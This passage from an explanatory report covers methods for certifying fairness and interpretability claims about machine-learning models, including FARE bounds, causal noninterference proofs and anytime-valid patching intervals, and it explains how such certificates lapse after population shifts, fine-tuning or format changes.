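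Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *FARE*, avoid having to search for the best adversary by restricting the encoder. A decision tree sorts people into a limited number of cells, and everyone in a cell gets the same representation. The best adversary then simply guesses whichever group is relatively more common in each cell, so its balanced accuracy is

½ Σᵢ max[P(cell i | A = 0), P(cell i | A = 1)].

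Suppose the noise in the screening example has a standard deviation of 1, and the encoder outputs only whether a test score is above zero. Half of group 0 and 79% of group 1 score above zero. The best adversary guesses group 1 for scores above zero and group 0 for the rest, so its balanced accuracy is ½(0.50 + 0.79) = 0.645. No rule that uses only this representation can have a gap of more than 0.29.

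With real data, the company has to estimate these shares from a sample. FARE adds margins for sampling error, so the certified limit holds with 95% confidence. In one test on health records, a classifier had a gap of 26.2% and the certified limit was 39.1%. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 more classifiers on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all had gaps below the limit.

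Because of this restriction, the most accurate FARE classifiers were up to 1.5 percentage points less accurate than classifiers trained on the original data. The certificates can also be loose. On one prediction task, the measured gap was at most 5%, but the certified limit was 57%. Larger samples make the limits tighter. The largest test used tabular census data from across the United States, which is much simpler than a language model's activations.

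Fair normalising flows, which Balunović and colleagues introduced in 2022, allow a richer representation. They use invertible networks, so engineers who know how likely each input is in each group can calculate the same for each representation, and then work out the best adversary directly. But engineers have to estimate the input probabilities from data, and Jovanović and colleagues point out that reliable estimates require restrictive assumptions, such as smoothly varying probabilities.

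Both methods limit only the difference between groups, so the certified gap could be zero even in the flipping model.

### No forbidden influence in the world

Noninterference in a decision program doesn't rule out A's influence through the other inputs either. The screening model satisfies noninterference because it never receives A. To cover A's effects on the other inputs, Teuber and Beckert combine the decision program with causal equations. The combined program calculates the features from A and a person's background noise, then makes the decision. The decision is counterfactually fair under those equations if the combined program satisfies noninterference.

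One of their examples adapts the red car case, replacing race with gender and colour with engine power. If the insurer uses engine power alone, 36% of drivers would get a different decision if their gender had been different. If it also uses gender, the share falls to zero.

Another example compares two lending rules in an imaginary world where older people live in areas that raise their credit scores. One rule uses only the score and therefore satisfies noninterference. The other also requires a higher score from older applicants. The chance that a person would get a different decision if they were in another age group is 27% under the first rule and 23% under the second, because the higher requirement partly offsets the advantage from where older people live.

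These proofs are about invented equations with a handful of variables. For real people, the same proof would show only that if the equations are true, the decision is fair. As we saw with the coin models, data may not determine whether the equations are true. Teuber and Beckert warn that an engineer might use such a proof as a "seal" of approval without understanding its assumptions, and they recommend publishing all the assumptions with the result.

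### Testing claims about a network's internals

Engineers may also want to certify an explanation of how a model works, such as a claim that certain attention heads carry a name's influence to the decision. Researchers usually support such claims by averaging the results of patching experiments. They often check the results as they go and stop when the evidence looks good, which makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable.

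Asiaee offers intervals that remain valid however often researchers check them and whenever they stop. Researchers first specify which inputs and interventions the claim covers. They can then concentrate their tests on likely failures, as long as they reweight the results to match the original specification. If they test many components and report the best one, they need to correct for the number tested.

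The largest model Asiaee tested was GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters), which had to complete sentences like the earlier one about Juana and Kristi. Patching 13 attention heads from the normal prompt into an altered one restored, on average, at least 90% of the normal behaviour. Certifying this took 102 tests. A set of only three heads met the same standard after 110 tests, so a certified explanation isn't necessarily the only one.

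Such results also depend on how severe the interventions are. Asiaee simplified a small image classifier by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. When each unit was swapped with a probability of 0.1, 64 tests were enough to certify at least 90% agreement between the best simplified version and the original. At a probability of 0.5, the two agreed only about 69% of the time.

Asiaee acknowledges that the method makes estimates reliable but can't show that an explanation captures the right causal structure. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists assumptions behind patching, including that the chosen components account for all the causal paths. A certificate of high average recovery therefore doesn't rule out that a forbidden factor affects the decision through other paths.

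### How certificates lapse

A certificate describes a particular model under particular conditions. The table shows what happens to each kind when those conditions change.

| Guarantee | New population | Fine-tuning | New input format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested pairs | Lapses | Lapses | Lapses |
| Every input in a defined set | Holds for inputs in the set | Lapses, unless it depends only on missing connections | Lapses for inputs outside the set |
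| Gap for later classifiers | Lapses | Lapses if the encoder changes, but not if only the classifier does | Lapses |
| No forbidden influence in the world | Lapses if the causal equations change | Lapses | Lapses until someone extends the equations |

A change in population can raise a model's failure rate far above the original bound, even if that bound was low. Suppose a model's failure rate is 0.1%, but all its failures involve one kind of applicant who makes up 1% of the test population. The failure rate for those applicants is 10%. If they make up 20% of applicants at another company, the overall failure rate rises to 2%. FARE's limit also no longer applies when the population changes, because the share of each group in each cell may change.

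Testers need to repeat the tests or proofs after fine-tuning, even if the training was unrelated to the forbidden factor, as Demir and colleagues showed in their experiments on training for helpfulness. An employer who uses a commercial model over the internet may not know that the provider has changed it.

Moving a sentence can be enough to create a new format. Consistency training often worked much less well when the cue moved to the end of the prompt, and a bound based on prompts with the cue at the start wouldn't have covered that case. Formal proofs also apply only to the inputs they cover. A proof for people who work between 1 and 100 hours a week doesn't apply to a record that lists 110. FARE's limit no longer holds if a customer adds another column, such as a postcode, to the certified representation, because the classifier can then learn about a person's group from that column.
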